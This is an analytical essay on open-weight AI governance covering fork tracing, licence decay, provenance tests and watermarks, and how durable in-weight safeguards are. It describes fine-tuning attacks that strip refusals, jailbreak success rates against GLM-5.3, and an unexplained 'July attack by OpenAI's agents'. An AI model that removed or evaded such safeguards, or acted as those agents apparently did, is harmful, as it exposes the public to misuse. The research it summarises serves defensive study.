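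Further training makes it harder to say whose model a fork is. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own total. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) still traced it to Llama 2 statistically. Nobody has settled how much new training would make such a model somebody else's.

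An adapter is a small file of changes to a model. The most popular technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few extra numbers to combine with them. An adapter uploaded on its own contains none of the developer's weights, but it is useless without them.

Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The result is nearly a copy of the original. In Bin Adil and Aamir's comparison, a heavily compressed version of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

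A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. The parents are usually fine-tunes of one developer's original model, so the merge still belongs to that developer's family, though several people can claim a share of the later training. Those shares can sometimes be recovered from the weights. The maker of Monarch-7B published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three parents, and Bin Adil and Aamir estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% using only samples of the weights.

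Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student may answer like the teacher without containing any of its weights, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent. A developer that objects to distillation has to rely on a term that covers outputs, because any right it has in its weights doesn't extend to the student. Some models are both forks and students. DeepSeek made one of its small R1 models by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so the weights descend from Llama, although much of the later training came from R1.

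### How quickly use restrictions disappear from view

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied whether people visibly pass on the use restrictions in licences. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between models and their parents. They then identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of derivation.

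Visible evidence of the restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. If all the originals show a restriction, the fitted share that still shows one after *h* steps is 0.5^(*h*/1.31), or about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. For example, three steps separate a restricted model from its descendant if a company fine-tunes it, a hobbyist merges the result with another model, and a third person quantises the merge. On this curve, about one in five such descendants would still display the restriction. The curve fits the data closely, but these percentages are estimates from the curve rather than counts of models.

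Xu and colleagues also measured the auditable proportion of models. A model is auditable if public licence information about it and its ancestors is enough to work out its status, even if no restriction applies. The proportion was 38% after one step, rose above half at some distances between two and four steps, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven.

A model can remain auditable after losing its restriction. If someone fine-tunes a restricted model and labels the result MIT, the restriction is no longer visible, but the model still has a clear licence. The two measures also cover different sets of lineages, so the 59% on the curve and the 38% after one step don't contradict each other.

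Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because that is where the share of auditable models first falls to 20% or less. I think this name makes the situation sound better than it is. With a threshold of 40%, the horizon would be a single step, and most descendants are only a few steps from their original.

Merges cause a further, smaller loss of licence restrictions. Makers put a permissive licence on 6.6% of merges that combined restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of merges whose parents with known terms were all restricted. The difference persisted after adjustments for factors such as the number of parents, but the adjustments didn't fully balance the models' ages, so changing licensing habits could explain part of it.

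These figures don't measure how often people break licences. Someone who uploads a quantised copy may leave the licence field empty yet use the model as its developer wished, or may copy the whole licence onto the page and then ignore it. The audit couldn't cover forks that companies keep on their own machines, and it left out repositories with restricted access. Meta restricts access to its official Llama downloads, so that exclusion may have removed some of the most carefully licensed models.

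The public data contains errors too. In a test on 200 licences, the automatic classifier recognised 81 of the 89 that restricted harmful uses and wrongly flagged three of the other 111. The method for finding parents was good overall, but it assigned a parent to nearly a third of the repositories that an AI judge found had none. These false parents could exaggerate the decay, because a model has no reason to repeat the restrictions of a model it wasn't built from.

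### The comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues argue that the loss comes from how people reuse models, not from openness itself. They compare models with PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where packages list the other packages they need in a machine-readable file. They scored licences from 0 (permissive) to 1 (the strictest sharing requirements) and followed the packages that depend on strictly licensed ones.

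The average score for software fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then mostly stayed between 0.3 and 0.42 through the fifth, while restrictions on models kept falling towards zero. But the first drop was about as steep for software as for models, so strict terms don't reliably survive in software either.

The comparison also leaves out packages with no identifiable licence, although missing information is the main problem on Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues reply that few packages lack a licence. Even if that is true, one study measures how strict licences are, while the other measures whether a restriction is visible at all. The PyPI figures support the idea that machine-readable records help, but they don't show how much the same records would help with models.

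### Simulated remedies

Hugging Face could try to fill in the missing licences. Xu and colleagues simulated several rules for doing this, applying each to a random share of the models without usable licence information. One rule gives a model the strictest terms found among its ancestors, and a variant does so only when the ancestors' terms agree. Both fail when no ancestor has usable terms. A third rule requires a declared licence for every selected model, and treats a model as restricted if it has no terms to inherit.

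| Share of unlabelled models targeted | Average horizon, strictest ancestor's terms | Average horizon, mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

At 75%, the horizon under either rule varied widely around its average. It could be close to its starting point or beyond 30 steps, depending on which models the simulation happened to fix.

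Mandatory declaration does better partly because the simulation counts a model as auditable once it has a definite label, and a model gets a restrictive label under the rule when nobody knows its real terms. Some of those models may have had no restrictions, so their users could get a clear but wrong answer.

### The licence on NVIDIA's Kimi K3 page

A licence label can also mislead when it is filled in. NVIDIA (2026) lists Kimi K3 in its own catalogue under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, with "Modified MIT License" as additional information. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 usually went by that name and had no special rule for hosts.

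The name isn't plainly wrong, since K3's terms could also be described as a modified MIT licence. But NVIDIA's description doesn't mention that many hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, and it calls the model "ready for commercial or non-commercial use" without qualification. A hosting company with $50 million in revenue that relied on this description instead of reading Moonshot's licence could unknowingly break its terms. NVIDIA also dates the release on Hugging Face to 16 July, 11 days before Moonshot published the weights.

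### Testing the weights

If a suspected fork is available to download, a developer can compare it directly with the original. Zhu and colleagues test whether two models were trained from separate random starting points. Before training, a model's weights are random numbers and the thousands of units in each layer are interchangeable. The starting weights influence which unit ends up doing which job. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's arrangement, while a separately trained model develops its own.

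The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, and checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions more often than expected by chance. It produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated. Among the 210 possible pairs of models from a set of 21 with the same design, the test identified all 69 related pairs. It also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

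Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and their tests did not classify the two as related. This addresses a defense an accused company might raise, that its model resembles the original only because both learned from the same public data.

Someone who disguises a fork can defeat the basic test, so Zhu and colleagues designed another that tolerates some disguises and can compare models with different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The second test has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, though its scores on 141 unrelated pairs of models looked as expected.

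Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to compare a model with 37 well-known original models. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. On a small benchmark, it identified the correct parent of all 13 derivatives and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. It gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

A tool that made no errors in 107 comparisons could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. Hugging Face has about 2.9 million model repositories, so even at a 1% error rate, checking all of them against one original could produce nearly 29,000 false matches. A developer can use such a tool to decide which models to examine more closely, but should have more evidence before accusing anyone.

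### Testing the answers

Many forks run behind a website or an app, where the developer can only ask questions and read the replies. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether one model was derived from another by comparing the words the two models choose. They reported that the test found 80–90% of derivatives, and that 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives.

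Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for mistakes that a suspected fork shares with the original model. They give the original thousands of multiple-choice questions and keep 40 that it answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. They then give those 40 questions to the suspected fork, with the options in different orders, and count how often it gives the same wrong answers.

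In a trial on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, the test caught 87.8% of the related pairs with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs. Four earlier methods caught between 7% and 19%, and the one by Nikolic and colleagues caught 19.4%.

This gap exists partly because many of the original models received plain text while the suspects received chat-style prompts, and the older methods are sensitive to that difference. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text throughout, the method by Nikolic and colleagues was slightly better at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, though Zhang and colleagues' method still caught more related pairs at the strict 1% threshold. A developer testing a commercial product usually can't choose the prompt format, so the mixed conditions are probably closer to real use.

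Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to fool their test, and they warn against using the test as the only basis for enforcement. Even in their favourable conditions, it missed about one in eight pairs of related models, so a negative result doesn't prove that a suspect model is unrelated.

A developer that recorded the order of its training data can also use that record to test whether a model is a fork of its own. Models tend to remember text from late in their training better than text from early on, and a fork inherits this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a suspected fork predicts each of the original model's training examples, and checks whether this correlates with the order in which the original was trained on them. If the developer shuffled its data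 randomly, an unrelated model would show this correlation only by chance.

Researchers tested a statistical method for tracing forks on more than 40 fine-tunes of two families of open models. In all but six cases, the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower. The method can also test text without access to the model that wrote it. One version needs only a few hundred tokens but requires retraining part of the original model, while another uses less computation but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

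This test's false-alarm rate has a mathematical basis, unlike that of most tests that examine a model's answers. But the test requires the training data in its original order. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish this, so an outside auditor would need their cooperation.

### Marks added before release

A developer can also prepare for tracing before it releases a model by planning a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text the model writes. For hosted models, the developer usually adds the watermark as the system chooses each word. Anyone running downloaded weights controls that process, so the developer of an open-weight model has to train the pattern into the weights.

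*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the available watermarking methods against ordinary changes such as quantisation, merging and fine-tuning. Most survived some of these changes, but none survived all of them. Someone who fine-tunes a model for better German may therefore weaken its watermark without knowing it was there.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, measured how much fine-tuning weakens a watermark. Before fine-tuning, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate recognised about 98% of the watermarked model's texts. After fine-tuning on a subject, it recognised 15–25% of texts on that subject and 28–40% of texts on other subjects.

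The researchers also found a way to help watermarks survive merges. During training, they repeatedly blend the marked model with the unmarked original and train the blend to keep the pattern. For one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. However, they tested fairly small models, and a developer can't add the mark to copies people have already downloaded.

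An inserted fingerprint is typically a secret prompt to which the model has learned to give a particular reply. The developer can send the prompt to a service it suspects of running a fork and check for that reply. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its fingerprint survived quantisation almost perfectly and never appeared in response to ordinary questions in its tests. Developers can use a fingerprint only on a model they can query, whereas a watermark can also help them trace an anonymous piece of text.

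These methods can establish that a product contains Llama, but not whether its owner broke the licence by using the model without permission or for a forbidden purpose.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi in the announcement. A user soon noticed a model name in Cursor's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, which he said accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said it had been a mistake not to credit Kimi from the start.

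Moonshot congratulated Cursor from its official account and said that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor didn't display K2.5's name, though it probably earned enough for the model's public licence to require it. If only the public licence applied, this looks like a breach. But Moonshot, the model's developer, said it had authorised the use, and the two companies could have agreed to different terms. Outsiders haven't seen their agreement, so the missing credit is weak evidence that Cursor broke any promise to Moonshot.

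Robinson's figure also doesn't settle whether Composer 2 is still Kimi. It measures how much of the computing each company did, not how much the weights changed. Cursor didn't publish Composer 2's weights, so outsiders couldn't compare them with Kimi's.

### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

The same month, the Japanese internet company Rakuten published Rakuten AI 3.0 under Apache 2.0 and presented it as a major Japanese model. Users found that its configuration file listed DeepSeek V3's architecture. They also complained that DeepSeek's licence notice was missing, and Rakuten appears to have added one afterwards.

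The configuration file strongly suggested that Rakuten's model was built from DeepSeek's weights, but it didn't prove it, because a company could use DeepSeek's architecture and train new weights from scratch. Because Rakuten had published its weights, anyone with enough computing power could compare them with DeepSeek's, which wasn't possible with Composer 2.

If the weights did come from a version of DeepSeek V3 under the MIT licence, Rakuten's main duty was to keep DeepSeek's notice. Leaving it out would have been a breach that Rakuten could fix by adding a text file. Much of the criticism was about whether Rakuten had been candid about how much of the model was Japanese, which the MIT licence doesn't regulate.

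Critics sometimes trace a fork from a name left in a file or a message, but statistical tests matter more when a company denies the connection. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group claimed in July 2025 that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights, while unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party repeated it. The high score didn't settle the dispute because the two sides hadn't agreed on anyone to judge it.

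### What Hugging Face can do

Hugging Face is in a better position than most developers to keep track of forks, because so many people publish them there. It already lets a model's owner require visitors to log in, share their contact details and accept the owner's conditions before they can access the files. The owner can also approve each request by hand. This gives the developer a record of who agreed to the terms. But anyone who then uploads a fork controls the fork's page and can leave it open to everyone.

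Hugging Face also controls what uploaders have to disclose. Its field for the parent model is optional, and it doesn't verify the answers. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to help fill in missing entries. It could refuse uploads that leave the field empty, though people might then enter anything to get past the form.

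Hugging Face could check those answers with an automatic test. At two minutes per model, testing all 2.9 million repositories would take one machine about 11 years, or 1,000 machines about four days. A bigger obstacle than computing power is deciding how to handle false alarms, merges with several parents, and originals that aren't in the reference collection. The test also couldn't detect distillation.

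Hugging Face can remove a model under its own content rules without deciding whether the developer owns copyright in the weights. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on posts from an offensive message board, but some people already had copies. If a developer sends a copyright notice instead, the uploader can object. Under American law, the site is then generally expected to restore the files within about three weeks unless the developer sues.

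Forks have their own pages on Hugging Face, so removing a model does not remove its forks. If a developer discovered a dangerous fault in an old model and asked the site to take down every descendant, it could start with the forks that name their parent. It would have to test other models to identify the rest.

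## Safeguards built into the weights and staged release

A developer can't repair or recall forks it can't find, so its power to prevent misuse is greatest before it publishes the weights. It can try to build in safeguards that will keep working once others have the weights, and it can keep the model on its own machines while outsiders test it.

### Safeguards beside the model and inside it

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. People who download the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring software because it runs beside the model. They still get the effects of the training, at least at first, because it changed the weights themselves.

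Casper and colleagues think external filters are worth releasing with a model, though trivial to disable. Tse and colleagues add that filters prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies a starting point for their own protections. A school that runs a homework tutor, for example, has good reason to keep the filter on. Only a safeguard built into the weights could hinder someone who wants to remove the filter.

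### What would count as durable

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard from weights that someone else holds. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal difficult. A safeguard can reasonably be called durable if removing it takes about as much effort as getting the dangerous ability some other way, such as training a new model.

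Researchers usually measure this effort in fine-tuning steps. At each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights slightly. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of cost, because someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can usually run several thousand more for little extra money.

Durability also depends on who is trying to remove the safeguard. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with money and expertise comparable to the model developer's. A safeguard that stops the first two groups may still fail to protect the public from them, because a professional team can remove it and upload the modified model for anyone to use. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable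 actor willing to share the modified model.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as typically adding a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps.

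That is why refusals are easy to remove. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by Mira Murati's AI company, Thinking Machines, concludes that a developer can't treat them as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. Making a model larger doesn't seem to help. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, a very large model, and it could still perform most of its normal tasks. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous abilities increase when its safeguards are removed.

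Fine-tuning a model on common, harmless datasets can also unintentionally weaken its refusals, so a clinic that trains a model on its own notes may make it less cautious without noticing.

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge that a model has already acquired. In one method, circuit breaking, developers train the model to scramble its internal signals when it deals with a dangerous subject. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that some of the best methods failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten examples. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, a user could supply the missing information in a prompt.

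### Tamper-resistant training and misleading tests

In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, then adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues published a well-known version called TAR in August 2024 and reported that it withstood much more fine-tuning than earlier safeguards.

That December, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and other defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that some safeguards that had looked durable failed after small changes to the test, such as reshuffling the training examples. The original tests had measured resistance to particular attacks, which readers could easily mistake for resistance to fine-tuning in general.

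O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was delicate and required a lot of compute. They also cite findings that it had limited resistance to fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

When a developer reports that an attack failed, a different attack might still succeed. The public needs to know the most that an attacker could achieve, but the developer's own tests can establish only a minimum. Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should report this uncertainty.

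### Filtering the training data

A developer can also prevent a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological weapons.

The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two suspicious terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was more than 8% of the total and included many harmless ones. Another version used a small AI classifier to identify harmless flagged documents and keep them in the last part of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

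The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest option on the original test scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their general abilities didn't measurably suffer.

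The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

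The attack was still small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as much text as the original training and about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors. Renting them for that long would cost less than $200 at the price Spheron listed in November 2026. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that more computing would be cheap but argue that good data would be harder to get. The public dataset they used, along with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000 to build, and a truly dangerous dataset might require rarer expertise.

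If they are right, filtering protects better against people who know little biology, and so can't easily assemble the missing material, than against a state laboratory that already has it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands how the effort of building a dataset of that material relates to the dataset's effect on a model.

The filter also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped the models resist this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

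O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such a passage could read it without the model's help. That is a good argument when one passage contains everything the person needs, but it is weaker when a capable model can search many papers, combine their results and explain them to a beginner. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI let the model browse the web because earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests.

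A developer that keeps its weights could benefit from the same weakness. It could train a model without the dangerous material, then connect the model to a database of that material only for customers it has vetted.

### Which abilities a filter can remove

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Removing toxic text from a model's training data doesn't reliably make the model harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because producing insults takes no precise knowledge, while laboratory work depends on specific facts that appear in only a few documents. They also tried teaching a model false biology, but this didn't clearly improve on filtering.

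Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, treat this as an open question. Thinking Machines hopes developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, but warns that a capable model might work out what a filter had removed.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence that a developer can't easily train a model to find vulnerabilities without also making it better at exploiting them. Z.AI deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Cornelißen notes that, by Z.AI's account, the model's cyber abilities developed faster than the company expected, with the greatest gains in the later stages of exploiting a flaw. Its score on ExploitBench,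 which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 for the previous version to 54.4. Its score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, rose only from 77.2 to 84.5. These are Z.AI's figures, and other changes in training could have contributed to the gains.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that the model's refusals would fail and measured what an attacker could then do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an adversary with strong technical skills, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this adversary using OpenAI's own training methods.

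They first produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, by one point, and fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

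OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss-120b also didn't reach that level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The study also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model averaged about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens their conclusion that it added little risk.

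OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, but the results looked much less impressive than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in the same way. The two models had similar general ability and, once refusals were removed from both, similar biology scores.

The two studies filtered their data differently, so their results don't really contradict each other. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their strictest filter flagged, whereas OpenAI reused an older filter and cut several biology datasets by about half. A model can still learn a fact from the half that remains. The comparison with o4-mini was also less controlled than the one by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained otherwise matching models with and without the filter. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a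 filter may determine whether it works, and complain that developers publish too few of them. The gpt-oss case does show that a developer can truthfully claim to have filtered a large model's data even when the filtering hasn't noticeably reduced the model's knowledge.

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended on the model being too weak to cause much additional harm even if its safeguards were removed. Thinking Machines used the same reasoning for its Inkling models in July 2026. It commissioned tests from four outside organisations and made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

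This reasoning gets harder to use as models improve, because a developer whose open model is the best in the world at hacking can't argue that attackers already have an equally capable one. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier.

### Encrypted weights and withheld modules

Encryption could, in principle, let a developer distribute weights and still control their use. The developer would publish the weights in encrypted form, and a processor would decrypt them only after receiving an authorised key. If the processor's owner could not access the decrypted weights, the developer could refuse keys to some people and perhaps stop renewing them for others.

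Google already offers a version of this for Gemini on customers' premises, but it chooses those customers. An open-weight developer would need protection that works on strangers' hardware. If one person extracted the decrypted weights and published them, the keys would be useless. Tse and colleagues call encrypted weights and keys managed on the processor promising, but report that nobody has demonstrated them for this purpose at the scale of frontier models.

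A developer could instead withhold part of the model. During training, it would direct dangerous abilities into a separate module, then publish everything else. The published part would contain little of these abilities for an attacker to recover, and the developer could offer the complete model to vetted customers as a hosted service. With data filtering, even vetted customers would lack these abilities unless the developer trained another model or supplied the information separately.

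Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this only on a small scale. A working version would have to keep traces of the withheld ability out of the rest of the model. This may be difficult for skills, such as programming, that the model also needs for ordinary work.

### Staged release

If a developer doesn't trust its safeguards to last, it can delay publishing the weights and use its control over the model in the meantime. In a staged release, it gradually gives access to more people, or more kinds of access to the same people, and observes the effects of each stage before starting the next. Thinking Machines describes several possible stages.

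| Stage | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted defenders | Send requests and look for weaknesses | Choose users, monitor them, change or withdraw the model |
| Monitored public access | Send requests | Monitor use, close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train their own versions on the developer's machines | Monitor use, maintain safeguards, revoke access |
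| Access to the model's internals for vetted researchers | Study how the model works and how it fails | Choose the researchers, and more if the weights stay on its machines |
| Open weights | Run, change and republish the model | Publish warnings and new versions |

Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend that stage. It concedes that customers can do more harm with fine-tuning than with hosted access alone.

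The stages help only if the developer is willing to stop. Thinking Machines says each step should depend on the evidence about the model and on how well defenders have prepared, and that the stages aren't a fixed sequence that ends automatically in open weights. It hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify a step or what should halt one. Without those rules, a developer under commercial pressure could treat almost any result as permission to continue.

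Inkling didn't go through all of these stages. Outside testers had early access, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the full weights were already on Hugging Face and that the model had just become available for fine-tuning on Tinker. Thinking Machines published its staged approach about two weeks later. Skipping stages is consistent with the company's view that Inkling was too weak to need more caution, but it means Inkling's release didn't test the approach.

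### From vetted testers to published weights

GLM-5.3 is a better test because Z.AI considered the model dangerous enough to delay. Z.AI announced it on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, saying it needed about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. It gave selected partners access first. The Standard reports that Z.AI planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme.

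Z.AI published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, under a licence that requires only the largest model hosts to pass a security review. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment ranking GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulations, but didn't work on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells closed models, so it had an interest in this result. The comparison also reflects how the models were released, because Anthropic can keep classifiers running beside Claude.

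Once the weights were public, Z.AI could no longer enforce its trusted access programme against people with their own copies. The programme could still restrict sensitive functions if the published weights lacked them. Any such omission probably made little difference, because Anthropic's testers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks. According to Kumari, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

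*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.AI's guardrails as temporary and contrasts them with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Temporary restrictions can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.AI planned similar audits of selected open-source projects and access to its model for defensive work.

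Two weeks is very little time for a program's maintainers to confirm each flaw and write a fix, and for its users to install it. Defenders had about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, but most of that time came from Anthropic's restrictions, not Z.AI's.

Z.AI argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of depending on a few closed providers. It had some evidence for this, because Hugging Face used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to respond to the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. The disagreement is about whether defenders will gain more than attackers, and neither company's tests measured that.

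### The Concordia AI–Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | Condition | Recommended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified for harm | Publish the weights |
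| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with particular safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone the release |

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. The framework recommends stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because more people can misuse them and the developer can't intervene. The developer makes an overall judgement instead of testing each factor separately, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

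In their framework, Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel. They write that vetted partners evaluated the model first, that access then widened, and that Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.AI helped write this description of its own conduct, and three of the framework's eight contributors are on its staff. The only source is Z.AI's post of 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. That post is good evidence of what Z.AI planned but can't show that the company finished the evaluations or what they found.

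Concordia AI had also praised the delay at the time. Its researcher Gabriel Wagner told The Standard that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. If so, the delay was a change in practice, regardless of its effect. Wagner is among the people thanked in the framework for their feedback.

The framework doesn't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone. If the model was yellow when Z.AI withheld the weights, full publication two weeks later made sense only if the risk had fallen enough to make it green. Better refusals couldn't have justified that change, because a green model's risk must be acceptable even after someone removes its refusals. Defenders could have reduced the risk by preparing, but they had only two weeks. Z.AI could instead argue that the model was green all along and that the delay was an extra precaution. The framework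 would be more convincing if it classified GLM-5.3 before and after the delay and explained why.

Other developers don't have to use the same zones. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed that evidence of safety should determine how openly a developer releases a model. They warned that one company could openly release a model that another would consider too dangerous to release that way. A careful developer's restraint would then delay such a release only until a less careful developer catches up.

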